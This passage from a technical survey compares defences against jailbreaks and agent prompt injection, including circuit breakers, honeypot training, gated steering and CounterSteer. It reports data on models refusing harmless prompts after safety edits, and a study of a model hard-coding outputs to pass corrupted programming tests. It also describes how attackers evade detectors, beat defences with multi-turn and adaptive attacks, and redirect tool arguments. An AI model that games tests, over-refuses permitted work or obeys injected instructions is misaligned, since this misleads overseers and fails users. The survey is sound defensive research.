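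Later tests confirmed that the result depends heavily on the attacker's settings. In *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025), embedding attacks on circuit breakers succeeded between 2% and 12% of the time across six configurations. Circuit breakers did better than a rival defence, RepBend, in one configuration (2% against 20%) but worse in another (12% against 2%). In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues used an attacker trained by reinforcement learning and reached a 100% success rate against circuit breakers on HarmBench, so they are vulnerable to text attacks as well as embedding attacks.

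### When the learned condition does not respond

Zou and colleagues limited their claims to single-turn conversations. Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, tested the rerouted Llama model against an automated attacker that could only exchange text with it. The attacker had up to ten turns and ten retries per attempt, and made 20 attempts at each of ten goals. It succeeded 54.2% of the time, only slightly less often than against the original model. The exact rate is uncertain because the automated judge sometimes disagreed with the researchers, but they confirmed five successful attacks by hand.

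To find out why, they trained small classifiers on the model's activations for single-turn examples from Zou and colleagues' two sets. The classifier for the rerouted model was 99.9% accurate on new single-turn examples. They then applied it to the harmful answers from the five confirmed attacks. With the full conversation in context, most of an answer's activations fell on the harmless side. When they replaced the conversation with a direct request for the same thing, the same answer's activations moved towards the harmful side.

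The rerouting was never triggered, much as a gate fails to activate when a score falls below its threshold. This undermines the assumption that a harmful answer has similar activations however the attacker obtains it.

More training data can reduce the problem. In *X-Boundary*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) retrained circuit breakers on harmful multi-turn conversations. They also tested their own method, X-Boundary, which adds a third loss to push harmful activations away from those for harmless requests on sensitive subjects. The table shows success rates for one multi-turn attack and refusals of harmless OR-Bench prompts.

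| Model | Attack success: original | Circuit breakers | X-Boundary | Harmless prompts refused: original | Circuit breakers | X-Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 58.5% | 16.5% | 16.5% | 8.0% | 36.0% | 8.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 76.0% | 15.5% | 17.5% | 1.7% | 34.0% | 5.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 70.0% | 15.0% | 16.0% | 4.3% | 55.0% | 10.3% |

Retraining made the models much more resistant and barely changed their scores for knowledge and mathematics, but the circuit-breaker models refused a third or more of the harmless prompts. Lu and colleagues attribute this to an imprecise boundary, since the activations for many harmless but sensitive requests were mixed in with the harmful ones. The borderline request at (3,1.5) in the linear example has the same problem. X-Boundary's results suggest that explicitly including borderline cases in training can prevent much of this over-refusal.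 Some remained, and on another test Llama still refused 28.7% of harmless prompts, up from 13.7%.

Over-refusal also varies with the training recipe and the test. In *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025), Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers refused 16.5% of harmless prompts, the lowest rate among the five methods compared. Mistral 7B refused 27.0% with circuit breakers and 8.5% with the paper's own method.

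### Further training can undo it

Fine-tuning can remove a condition built into the weights. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) applied circuit breaking to a 6.9-billion-parameter model to suppress biological knowledge related to weapons. When they then fine-tuned the model on ordinary encyclopedia text, the protection quickly disappeared. A developer who adapts a rerouted model for a new task could therefore remove the safeguard by accident, so the safeguard needs retesting after every round of training.

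In the same experiments, models trained on data filtered to remove dangerous material could still use that material when a passage in the prompt supplied it. Circuit breaking largely prevented this, but fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage defeated every defence in the study.

### Training with honeypots

Simko, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Honeypots*, expect some attacks to succeed and try to make the resulting answers less useful. A honeypot is an answer that looks like harmful help but contains nothing an attacker could use. In the training data, a group of automated judges flagged 90.6% of honeypots and 93.3% of genuinely harmful answers as harmful. Human raters could tell them apart, scoring honeypots 1.50 and harmful answers 3.38 for usability on a scale from 0 to 4.

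Both kinds of answer count as failures in training, but an extra loss makes the honeypot the preferred one. Let s be the average log-probability per token that the model assigns to an answer. The loss is

−log σ(β(s_honeypot − s_harmful − m)),

where σ is the logistic function used in the probes above, m is a margin and β sets the steepness. It falls as the honeypot becomes more likely relative to the harmful answer.

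Simko and colleagues added this to circuit breakers and saw a risk that, under the combination, the model could shift its activations enough to satisfy the rerouting loss without making harmful text much less likely. For example, suppose an activation has a third number and changes from (3,2,0) to (3,2,100). Its cosine similarity with the original falls from 1 to 0.04, so the rerouting loss nearly vanishes, but the first two numbers are unchanged and later layers might still be able to use them.

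The preference loss can leave both the honeypot and the harmful answer too likely, because it depends only on the difference between their scores. Scores of −0.5 for the honeypot and −1 for the harmful answer give the same loss as −4.5 and −5, but the harmful answer's typical probability per token is about 0.37 in the first case and 0.007 in the second. Simko and colleagues therefore added a direct penalty that applies whenever either answer is too likely. They present the problem as a risk rather than something they observed, and their main comparison doesn't isolate the penalty's effect.

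They tested the models with embedding attacks and with an attacker trained by reinforcement learning on the target's answers. The table gives two success rates for each case. The first is an average over four judges, and the second comes from a judge instructed to count only usable help.

| Model and attack | No defence | Circuit breakers | With honeypots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, embeddings | 72.0% / 36.0% | 51.8% / 12.2% | 46.5% / 7.3% |
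| Llama 3 8B, learning attacker | 84.9% / 66.3% | 47.4% / 12.7% | 54.6% / 20.0% |
| Qwen 3 8B, embeddings | 59.0% / 57.0% | 45.8% / 6.1% | 32.6% / 2.4% |
| Qwen 3 8B, learning attacker | 77.3% / 60.0% | 72.8% / 44.4% | 55.1% / 8.3% |

The study also tests circuit breakers independently. Against the learning attacker, they reduced usable help considerably on Llama but much less on Qwen, and all the average rates were far above the 3.8% in the original tests. The results depend heavily on the judge. On Llama with circuit breakers, the learning attacker's success rate ranged from 12.7% to 98.0% across judges.

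Honeypot training improved results in three of the four cases. The largest gain was on Qwen, where usable help under the learning attacker fell from 44.4% to 8.3% and human ratings of usability fell from 1.95 to 0.84. On Llama, the same attacker did better after honeypot training. Simko and colleagues had chosen the training settings using embedding attacks and kept them for the learning attacker. For Llama, they had chosen the strongest preference setting available. Accuracy on ordinary benchmarks fell by at most about 1.5 points. Honeypot training brought no consistent improvement against a stronger attacker who could optimise embeddings on a large collection of usable harmful answers.

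## What each approach costs in capability

A safety edit can make a model refuse harmless requests or answer them less well. A benchmark that measures only one of these effects can miss the other.

### Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones

PatchBench measures refusals among harmless requests that closely resemble a harmful one, where refusals are most likely. To find real failures to repair, Canesse and colleagues put 15,314 harmful prompts to eight open models and kept 50 cases per model in which the model had given usable harmful help. A language model then wrote 29 neighbours for each prompt kept. Nineteen are harmful variants, such as paraphrases, translations and misspelled versions. The other ten are harmless. Five keep the structure of the original request but ask for something innocent, and five reuse its alarming words in an innocent question.

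The researchers tested four methods on four of the models. The methods were CAST, AdaSteer, AlphaSteer and a fixed edit that adds a refusal vector to every prompt. Each cell of the table gives the percentage of harmful prompts (the original and its variants) that the model refused, followed by the percentage of harmless neighbours that it did not refuse.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen 2.5 3B |
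|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 31.2 / 97.1 | 32.2 / 99.2 | 18.2 / 98.8 | 40.1 / 98.6 |
| Fixed edit | 88.4 / 47.8 | 89.9 / 63.2 | 87.1 / 28.4 | 95.6 / 66.8 |
| CAST | 81.5 / 70.8 | 67.5 / 91.4 | 58.5 / 76.8 | 82.5 / 82.4 |
| AdaSteer | 88.5 / 65.3 | 77.2 / 96.0 | 87.6 / 86.7 | 87.9 / 84.4 |
| AlphaSteer | 87.7 / 73.8 | 73.2 / 95.8 | 65.8 / 94.8 | 92.5 / 94.2 |

The fixed edit protected Gemma and Llama no better than AdaSteer did, and it made Gemma refuse seven in ten harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones. Mistral was the only model on which it stopped many more harmful prompts than any other method, 89.9% against 77.2% for AdaSteer, but it also lowered the share of harmless requests answered by 33 percentage points.

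CAST used the same refusal vector and dose as the fixed edit, so comparing their two rows nearly isolates the effect of the gate. On Gemma, the gate prevented refusals of about half of the harmless neighbours but let through 29 percentage points more of the harmful prompts. On Llama, it reduced refusals of harmless neighbours by 23 points and refusals of harmful prompts by 7.

These scores come from WildGuard, an automated judge that agreed with the majority of three human raters on 92.6% of a sample. When Canesse and colleagues had a different language model write the neighbours, the four methods' average scores changed by about two points or less, except that CAST's average for harmless neighbours fell from 80.3% to 73.9%. This suggests that a hard threshold is more sensitive to how harmless prompts are worded.

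The ranking changed on the much larger Llama 4 Scout (109 billion parameters). With the fixed edit, the model still answered 94.5% of harmless neighbours, compared with only 74.8% with AlphaSteer. But the fixed edit also stopped only 62.5% of harmful prompts, against 79.7% for AlphaSteer, so its dose may have been weaker relative to the model. Testing each method at a single dose can't show whether one method is better or was just applied more weakly. CAST stopped only 44.6% of harmful prompts and left the model answering the same share of harmless neighbours as the fixed edit did, so on this model its gate reduced protection without preserving any more harmless answers.

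### What MMLU misses

Canesse and colleagues also ran MMLU on the edited models. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen 2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed edit | −6.20 | −21.62 | −17.20 | −20.81 |
| CAST | −0.07 | −1.16 | −0.52 | −3.44 |
| AdaSteer | −5.81 | −11.85 | −4.00 | −2.50 |
| AlphaSteer | −2.50 | −10.29 | −10.20 | −4.88 |

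On Llama, CAST lowered the MMLU score by 0.07 points and the score on harmless neighbours by 26.3 points. A developer who looked only at MMLU would conclude that the edit had almost no effect on capability.

Dividing CAST's loss by the fixed edit's loss shows roughly how much of the damage remains with a gate. On MMLU, this share ranges from 1% on Llama to 17% on Qwen. On harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, it ranges from 22% on Mistral to 53% on Llama. MMLU is an easy test for conditional methods because exam questions look nothing like harmful requests, so a gate seldom fires on them.

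The neighbour test also misses some damage, because it counts any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, however bad. With AdaSteer, Mistral still answered 96.0% of harmless neighbours but lost nearly 12 points on MMLU. AlphaSteer shows the same pattern on Mistral and Gemma. These edits seem to have made the models less accurate without making them refuse.

Research on steering for purposes other than refusal also gives reason not to rely on one benchmark. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 ways of making two Gemma 2 models express a chosen concept, and measured side effects on fluency, knowledge, mathematics, bias and jailbreak resistance, among other things. Stronger steering generally did more damage, and the ranking of methods changed from one measure to another. No activation steering method achieved a stronger effect than a well-written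 prompt without also doing more damage on average.

On the 2B model, adding a difference-in-means vector lowered the relevance of answers by 0.27 on a two-point scale in English but by an average of 0.61 in four other languages, although the intended effect was equally strong. How far this applies to refusal vectors is unknown, but testing only in English could understate how much they reduce capability.

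### The AlphaSteer comparison

Sheng and colleagues compared AlphaSteer with a wider range of defences, including circuit breakers and AlphaSteer's refusal vector applied to every input. The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 8B. The second column is an average over seven jailbreak methods. XSTest here contains only harmless questions that sound alarming, and AlpacaEval is the share of comparisons a model wins against the unedited model.

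| Method | Attacks stopped | XSTest answered | AlpacaEval | MATH500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 48.0% | 92.4% | 50.0% | 45% | 81% |
| Always-on vector | 100% | 4.0% | 10.4% | 37% | 65% |
| Jailbreak Antidote | 76.9% | 84.8% | 47.3% | 43% | 81% |
| Surgical | 82.8% | 62.0% | 47.0% | 48% | 80% |
| CAST | 80.6% | 90.0% | 31.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Circuit breakers | 84.4% | 84.8% | 23.7% | 18% | 48% |
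| AlphaSteer | 91.9% | 91.2% | 48.1% | 46% | 84% |

The mathematics scores come from 100 questions each, so differences of a few points mean little. The larger gaps are far beyond chance.

On the other two models, the table gives the share of attacks stopped and the average of the four usefulness scores.

| Method | Qwen 2.5 7B: attacks stopped | Qwen 2.5 7B: usefulness | Gemma 2 9B: attacks stopped | Gemma 2 9B: usefulness |
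|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 20.6% | 77.6 | 24.7% | 63.8 |
| Always-on vector | 100% | 19.7 | 99.4% | 2.4 |
| Jailbreak Antidote | 47.1% | 63.9 | 43.9% | 53.4 |
| Surgical | 80.3% | 53.5 | 42.1% | 59.2 |
| CAST | 67.3% | 30.1 | 73.0% | 25.3 |
| Circuit breakers | 86.6% | 33.9 | 70.1% | 58.4 |
| AlphaSteer | 97.3% | 75.9 | 98.2% | 62.4 |

The always-on vector stopped nearly every attack on all three models but left none of them usable. Llama's main problem was refusal, as it answered only 4% of the XSTest questions. Qwen still answered 71.6% of them, but its GSM8K score fell from 96% to 1%. The judge counted any attempt at an answer as compliance, even a wrong one, so Qwen's compliance rate did not reflect that the model had largely stopped working. This loss of capability may also explain some of the vector's success against attacks. The attack judge had to choose between "reject" and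 "jailbreak", with no option for meaningless text, which the vector produced in one published example.

Circuit breakers look much worse in the tests by Sheng and colleagues than in those by Zou and colleagues and by Lu and colleagues, who found almost no loss of capability. Zou and colleagues released rerouted versions of two models, but Sheng and colleagues tested different models, so they presumably had to train their own rerouted versions. A different training recipe is the most likely reason for the gap, because the amount of capability lost to rerouting depends on how well the retained data cover ordinary tasks.

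In the same study, ordinary refusal training also reduced Llama's MATH500 score from 45% to 27%, so circuit breakers aren't the only method that does this kind of damage.

### Why CAST failed at mathematics in only one study

With CAST applied, Llama 3.1 8B scored zero on both mathematics tests in Sheng and colleagues' study but lost little on MMLU in PatchBench. Both studies tested the same model, so a difference in models can't explain the different results.

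The choice of benchmark probably explains most of the difference. The zeros came from a threshold that classified mathematics as harmful. Most MMLU questions are not mathematics problems, so a gate with this defect could still leave them unaffected. That evidently happened in PatchBench, where the same vector at the same dose lowered Llama's score by 6.20 points when it was always on, but by only 0.07 points when it was gated.

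Calibration may also have contributed. Canesse and colleagues chose CAST's layer and threshold on prompts that included harmless requests resembling harmful ones, which are harder to distinguish from harmful requests than everyday instructions are. The resulting gate may therefore never misfire on mathematics. Running the PatchBench version of CAST on GSM8K would confirm or refute this inference.

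The strength of an intervention affects how much capability the model loses when a gate misfires, but not whether the gate fires, because the gate scores the prompt before adding anything. Sheng and colleagues' version of CAST scored zero, which suggests that it used a strong intervention, whereas the fixed edit in PatchBench left Llama able to answer most of the MMLU questions it had answered before.

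### Why AlphaSteer's cost differed

AlphaSteer caused almost no loss of capability in Sheng and colleagues' tests, but in PatchBench it lowered MMLU scores by about ten points on both Mistral 7B and Gemma 3 4B. The original study did not test either model or use MMLU. On Llama, the only model in both studies, the MMLU score fell by 2.5 points.

Yet even on Llama, the two studies report very different effects on over-refusal. Compliance fell by 1.2 points on harmless XSTest questions in one study and by 23.3 points on harmless PatchBench neighbours in the other. The choice of benchmark explains part of the gap. XSTest questions share alarming words with harmful requests in general, whereas a PatchBench neighbour copies the wording or structure of one particular failure. Canesse and colleagues also fitted AlphaSteer to harmful prompts of the same kind as those in the test, which should help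 it catch the harmful variants but may also make the model refuse their harmless neighbours.

The harmless calibration data are another possible cause, since AlphaSteer protects only the directions that those data cover. Sheng and colleagues used about 10,000 everyday instructions from Alpaca, 4,000 prompts from Coconot (a collection about when a model should decline) and 900 mathematics problems. PatchBench used only Alpaca and Coconot. The missing mathematics problems are probably not the cause, because removing them from the original version changed little. But the amount of data matters a great deal, since compliance on XSTest fell from 91.2% to 58% when Sheng and colleagues cut their harmless set to 3,000 prompts.

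The share of directions that the edit may use also affects capability. Raising it from 60% to 99% reduced Llama's GSM8K score from 84% to 33%. A fit that suits one model may therefore be too aggressive for another.

Prompt format may also matter. Every MMLU question has a list of answer choices, as do some PatchBench requests and their structural neighbours. With AlphaSteer, Llama mostly refused neighbours that shared the structure of a harmful request, and seldom those that shared its words. If multiple-choice questions were common in the harmful training data and rare in the harmless data, the edit would treat the format itself as a sign of harm. This is a conjecture, and the results on Mistral and Gemma count against it. MMLU fell most on those two models, yet with AlphaSteer they refused few neighbours of either kind.

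Dose is the weakest explanation on Llama, where both groups used a strength of 0.5. Their edits may still differ in size, because the groups built their refusal vectors from different prompts. Sheng and colleagues also chose the layers where the edit best separated harmful from harmless prompts, while Canesse and colleagues edited the middle half of the layers in every model. On Mistral and Gemma, dose, layers and data all remain possible causes.

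### The cost across ordinary traffic

Suppose 0.1% of a million requests are harmful, and a gate catches 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. The gate acts on 900 harmful requests and 19,980 harmless ones, whereas a fixed edit acts on all 999,000 harmless requests.

If both systems apply the same edit, the gate can't spoil more harmless requests than the fixed version does, because it acts on a subset of them. The comparison becomes interesting when the fixed edit is gentler. Let q be the share of all harmless requests that the fixed edit spoils, f the gate's false-positive rate, and k the share of wrongly flagged requests that the gated edit spoils. The gated edit costs less when

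f·k < q.

In Bosco and Srinivasan's test, the edited model refused 94% of the harmless prompts that the detector wrongly flagged (k = 0.94). If the detector wrongly flags 2% of 999,000 harmless requests (f = 2%), the gate spoils about 18,800 of them. A fixed edit that spoils only 1% of harmless requests spoils 9,990, roughly half as many. The gate would need a false-positive rate below 1.06% to spoil fewer than the fixed edit. At 0.05%, the rate at which Anthropic's final system flagged production traffic, it would spoil about 470.

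A gate also misses harmful requests that a fixed edit would have reached. Let B and M be the numbers of harmless and harmful requests, d the share of harmful requests that the gate catches, and e the share of harmful answers that the edit prevents when it acts. As before, C is the cost of spoiling a harmless request and H the harm from answering a harmful one. The gated system is better overall when

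B(q − fk)·C > M(1 − d)e·H.

If a strong fixed edit spoils 20% of harmless requests, e is 0.9, and the gate spoils every request it wrongly flags, then gating saves 179,820 harmless requests and lets through 90 more harmful answers. Gating is better unless preventing one harmful answer justifies spoiling about 2,000 harmless requests. Few developers would accept that trade-off to prevent insults or petty fraud. Many would accept it to prevent help with a biological weapon, although a more sensitive gate might then be better than editing every request.

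The comparison depends heavily on q, which no benchmark measures directly. A rough estimate can combine the two PatchBench results for Llama. It assumes that 1% of harmless requests closely resemble harmful ones and are refused at the rate for harmless neighbours, and it treats the MMLU loss as the share of other requests that each intervention spoils. CAST would then spoil about 3,300 of the 999,000 harmless requests, and the fixed edit about 66,000. Nearly four-fifths of the requests CAST spoils would be among the 1% that resemble harmful ones, compared with under a tenth for the fixed edit. The assumed 1% could be far too low for a service used by nurses or security researchers, and the gate's advantage would then be smaller.

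A gate can also save computation. *SingProbe Technical Report* (Ant Group, 2026) describes a medical system that steers a 100-billion-parameter model's choice of words away from that of a second version trained to make medical errors. Running both versions all the time would roughly double the computation, so a probe monitors the answer and starts the second version only for a limited stretch when an error seems likely. If the second version ran on only 2.1% of requests, the rate at which the gate in the example above acts, the extra computation would be about 2%. Adding a vector takes almost no computation with or without a gate, so this argument applies only to interventions that require a lot of it.

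### Reasoning models and long tasks

Most of these measurements come from short answers by chat models with fewer than ten billion parameters. Sheng and colleagues list large reasoning models as untested. In a long task, the model may generate tens of thousands of tokens under the edit, so a small disturbance at each step has many chances to cause an error.

The best recent evidence on such tasks concerns cheating rather than refusal. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.5-27B on programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, which the model could pass only by cheating, for example by hard-coding the expected output. They built their vectors from runs of up to 120 turns and about 80,000 tokens each. The unedited model cheated on 27% of the corrupted problems and solved 75% of the original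 ones.

One study compared adding a vector to every reasoning token with capping, which removes only the excess when an activation goes too far in the cheating direction. Capping reduced cheating to 3% or less without significantly changing the share of original problems solved. The best result came from a fixed addition of a vector optimised to make honest statements more likely and cheating statements less likely. Cheating fell to zero and the solve rate rose to 82%, though the rise may be due to chance. These results don't show that a fixed edit necessarily harms performance on long tasks.

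Capability probably fell so little because of the behaviour being steered. Steering towards honesty doesn't interfere with a model that is already programming honestly, whereas steering towards refusal makes it harder for a model to answer a harmless request. Meek and colleagues also had a simpler option that worked nearly as well: written instructions against cheating reduced it to 2%. Conditional edits also needed adjusting for new work. To use their vectors on ordinary language tasks, the researchers set aside 91 of 400 examples to choose new settings. On those tasks, they checked only that the answers were not degenerate, not that they were good.

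Capping can reduce capability more if the direction is slightly wrong. *The Assistant Axis* also reports capping Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B along the main direction in which personas vary, which is very similar to the assistant direction. Both models, especially Qwen, lost more capability than when capped along the assistant direction, and the caps were less effective against jailbreaks.

In Dong and colleagues' prompt injection experiments on agents, an always-on warning reduced the number of completed tasks more than a gated one did, which is the opposite of the cheating study's result. The warning is text, so this is only indirect evidence about activation edits. A direct test would apply a refusal vector to an agent during long, harmless tasks, in both fixed and gated form, and count how many tasks the agent finishes with each.

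## Whether adversaries can evade each approach

An attacker can beat a gated edit in two ways. The attack can slip past the detector, so that the model runs unedited, or it can trigger the edit and succeed anyway. Suppose the gate misses a share m of attacks. If p₀ is the attack success rate without the edit and p₁ the rate with it, the overall rate is

m·p₀ + (1 − m)·p₁.

Suppose attacks succeed 50% of the time without the edit (p₀ = 0.5) and 2% of the time with it (p₁ = 0.02). A gate that misses 5% of attacks then gives an overall success rate of 4.4%. If the attacker learns to avoid detection and the miss rate rises to 60%, the success rate rises to 30.8%, even though the edit is as strong as before. With the edit always on, the success rate would stay at 2%.

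### What the miss-rate model assumes

Subtracting p₁ from the overall rate leaves the cost of the gate:

m(p₀ − p₁).

This is never negative if the edit doesn't help the attacker, so gating the edit can't make it more protective than leaving it on. The result depends on three assumptions.

An edit doesn't always reduce attack success. In one of Russinovich's tests of CounterSteer, applying the edit too weakly raised the attack success rate from 80.8% to 92.3%. If other edits behave this way, an attacker might gain more by partly weakening a graded edit than by switching it off.

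The formula also treats missed and detected attacks as equally effective. Disguising an attack may make it less effective, which would lower p₀ for the attacks that get through. But this needn't protect the defender much. In the gate-aware attack on Falcon-Mamba, 95% of attempts succeeded once the detector stopped firing.

Finally, the comparison holds the dose constant. A gate spares most harmless requests, so a developer may be able to afford a stronger edit behind it. Suppose a fixed edit has to be so gentle that 10% of attacks succeed, while a stronger gated edit would let through only 2% of those it acts on. The gated edit is then safer if

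m < (0.10 − 0.02)/(0.5 − 0.02) ≈ 17%.

Dong and colleagues came close to testing the formula when they compared keeping AGRI's inserted warning always on with inserting it only when a probe triggered it. Attack success rates were similar for the two setups on each of the six models. The probe setup did worst relative to the always-on warning on Qwen3.5-2B, where attacks succeeded 7.7% of the time without a defence, 2.3% with the warning always on and 3.2% with the probe. These figures imply a miss rate, m, of about 17%, compared with less than 1% on Qwen3.5-9B.

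Those attacks were not aimed at the probe. In another test, an automated attacker kept revising the injected text until the agent obeyed, and the probes still reached AUROCs of 0.999 on Qwen3-8B and 0.992 on Gemma-4-31B. But Dong and colleagues acknowledge that they never optimised an attack directly against the probe or AGRI, so the miss rate under such an attack is unknown.

### How CounterSteer finds its direction

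CounterSteer is the main test of a fixed edit against attackers who know about it. It tries to remove the signal that makes a model treat retrieved text as an instruction. Russinovich fitted a direction for this signal in gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, using 576 episodes (24 samples, each with 24 versions of a planted instruction). For each episode, he averaged the activations over the planted text and subtracted the average for comparable episodes from the same sample, so that the subject of the text would not influence the result. The direction is the difference between the mean of these values for instructions the model followed and the mean for those it resisted.

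He then ranked candidate directions by whether separate parts of the data gave similar vectors, and by whether a vector could predict obedience to a kind of instruction left out of the fit. In the decisive causal test, subtracting the direction had to make the model follow fewer injected instructions, adding it had to make the model follow more, and the model had to keep working in both cases. On Llama 3.1 8B, adding the direction raised attack success from 13.5% to 55.8%. On Gemma-4-31B, attacks already succeeded every time, so he could test only subtraction.

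This check matters because a direction can detect attacks well but be useless for stopping them. One rejected candidate cleanly separated new attacks from resisted ones, but steering along it left attack success at about 30%.

### The edit on every tool-result token

While the model reads a tool result, CounterSteer changes every token's activation at three layers:

h' = |h|·(h − ασd)/|h − ασd|

Here d is the fitted direction with length 1, σ is the standard deviation of the fitting activations along d, and α is the dose. The subtraction weakens the signal, and the rescaling restores the activation's original length, so only its direction changes.

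Suppose d = (0,1) and ασ = 4.

| Token in a tool result | Activation before | Activation after |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | (3,0) | (1.8,−2.4) |
| Injected instruction | (3,4) | (5,0) |
| Injected instruction with a stronger signal | (3,6) | (5.6,3.7) |

The edit removes the signal from the weaker injection but leaves some of it in the stronger one. It also moves ordinary text, which explains why the defence can interfere with useful work. CounterSteer doesn't edit the system prompt, the user's message or the tokens the model generates, although the edited tokens affect the generated ones through attention.

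### Results on five models

Russinovich tested five open models on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent handles simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks. The table gives attack success over about 180 cases, and the number of harmless tasks completed as a percentage of the number completed without the defence.

| Model | Attack success: undefended | Attack success: CounterSteer | Harmless tasks completed |
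|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 47.5% | 7.9% | 94.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 48.9% | 7.2% | 94.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 23.9% | 0.6% | 92.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 22.2% | 5.6% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.0% | 5.0% | 100% |

The Llama result is weak evidence of how much the defence reduces performance on harmless tasks, because Llama completed only about a quarter of them even without the defence. The figure for gpt-oss-20b excludes errors that the benchmark counts for differences in special spaces and hyphens. With those errors included, the figure is 85.2%.

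On gpt-oss-20b, all 14 attacks that still succeeded against CounterSteer involved users who had told the agent to follow instructions in the retrieved text. In the other 141 cases, CounterSteer reduced successful attacks from 55 to zero. Russinovich excludes this kind of delegated authority from the defence's scope because the user arguably asked the agent to obey the text.

The defence reduces performance more when the agent has to reason closely about the edited text. With test questions placed inside tool results, gpt-oss-20b's GSM8K score stayed at 91.2%, but its MMLU score fell from 81.0% to 70.2%. Its score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, fell from 67.2% to 52.0%, which is unsurprising because the edit is meant to weaken instructions in tool results. GLM-4.5-Air lost nothing on AgentDojo, but on AgentDyn, a harder benchmark, it completed only 78.8% as many harmless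 tasks as it did without the defence.

Part of the drop in task completion comes from the size of the edit rather than its direction. In an earlier AgentDojo run, two random vectors of the same size reduced it by 22 and 27 percentage points, compared with 14.5 for the fitted vector.

### The same attacker against other defences

AutoDojo is an automated attacker that rewrites injected text against the live, defended agent. Russinovich gave it six rounds and ran it on 36 combinations of task set, attack goal and place of injection. The table compares several kinds of defence, and its last column again gives harmless tasks completed relative to the undefended model, from separate AgentDojo runs.

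| Defence | How it works | Attack success: gpt-oss-20b | Attack success: Qwen3-30B | Harmless tasks: gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 67.3% | 73.0% | 100% |
| CounterSteer | Fixed edit to tool-result tokens | 17.5% | 18.8% | 90.6% |
| AGRI | Probe that triggers a warning | 14.3% | 41.1% | 78.0% |
| SecAlign | Fine-tuning | 16.0% | Not tested | 90.4% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 16.6% | 36.0% | 58.2% |
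| DeBERTa | Filter | 14.6% | Not tested | 47.2% |
| PromptGuard-2 | Filter | 52.7% | 67.0% | 100% |
| CachePrune | Removes parts of the stored tool text | 30.5% | 55.8% | 88.7% |
| Spotlighting | Marks tool text in the prompt | 58.5% | Not tested | 92.5% |

The filters are separate classifiers that delete tool messages they flag. PIGuard and DeBERTa kept attack success on gpt-oss-20b as low as CounterSteer did, but they deleted more than half of the harmless messages. PromptGuard-2 deleted no harmless messages but gave little protection. If every deletion stops an attack, p₁ is zero, and the formula implies that PromptGuard-2 missed about 78% of attacks on gpt-oss-20b and 92% on Qwen3-30B.

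AGRI gave the lowest attack success on gpt-oss-20b but lost more than twice as much useful work as CounterSteer. On Qwen3-30B, it lost no useful work but let through more than twice as many attacks. The probes had AUROCs above 0.99, and the warning often failed after the probe had fired correctly, because the model followed the injection anyway. The main problem therefore seems to be p₁ in the formula, rather than attackers fooling the gate (m). Russinovich built this version of AGRI from its published description, so the original might perform differently.

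The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of a gate, since CounterSteer and AGRI differ both in when they act and in what they do. A better test would put CounterSteer's own edit behind a probe. If the probe missed 10% of attacks, attack success on gpt-oss-20b would, by the formula, rise from 17.5% to 22.5%. Some developers would accept that increase in exchange for recovering up to about 9% of harmless tasks, the share lost to the fixed edit.

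SecAlign, which trains the model to ignore injected instructions, matched CounterSteer on protection and useful work. For a developer who can fine-tune the model, the only clear advantage of CounterSteer's fixed edit in these results is that it is easier to remove. CounterSteer also did poorly on Llama 3.1 8B, lowering AutoDojo's success rate only from 37.7% to 30.7%, while CachePrune lowered it to 25.2%.

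Six rounds of rewriting raised the attacks' success rate against CounterSteer on gpt-oss-20b by only 2.8 percentage points, from 14.7%. But six is few rounds, and Nasr and colleagues found that stronger adaptive attacks defeat many published defences, including circuit breakers, which have no separate gate to evade.

### Giving the attacker the exact vector

Russinovich tested whether a fixed vector still protects a model when the attacker knows it. The attacker had the exact vector and dose used on gpt-oss-20b and could compute gradients through the defended model. The attack ran for up to 500 optimisation steps on each of 52 samples and succeeded on two (3.8%, 95% confidence interval 1.1% to 13.0%).

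Another simulated attacker had to recompute the vector from the published procedure. The recomputed vector was almost identical to the original, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.97, but all 12 attacks failed. CounterSteer's resistance in these tests evidently didn't depend on keeping the vector secret.

These tests cover one model and one objective, which was to make the agent call a tool the attacker chose. The optimiser ran only once per sample. A similar test on Qwen3-30B was inconclusive, partly because the optimisation reached its limit before finishing.

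Of 2,052 attacks replayed from a public red-teaming competition, 128 worked on gpt-oss-20b without a defence and none worked with CounterSteer. The contestants had designed their attacks for other models and defences, which explains the low starting rate. The replay is useful evidence about human-written attacks, but it doesn't show how well the contestants could do if they designed attacks against CounterSteer.

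### Manipulated tool arguments

CounterSteer's main weakness is against attacks that change what the agent passes to a tool without changing which tool it chooses. For example, the agent might send the email the user requested, but to an address the attacker chose.

An attacker who could only submit text and observe the result succeeded against CounterSteer on gpt-oss-20b in 13 of 18 samples, with 24 attempts allowed per sample. When the goal was to make the agent call the wrong tool, the attacker succeeded on only 3.

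| Defence | Samples with manipulated arguments | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 of 18 | 70.8% |
| Spotlighting | 18 of 18 | 59.5% |
| CachePrune | 17 of 18 | 60.4% |
| CounterSteer | 13 of 18 | 30.3% |
| SecAlign | 1 of 18 | 0.2% |

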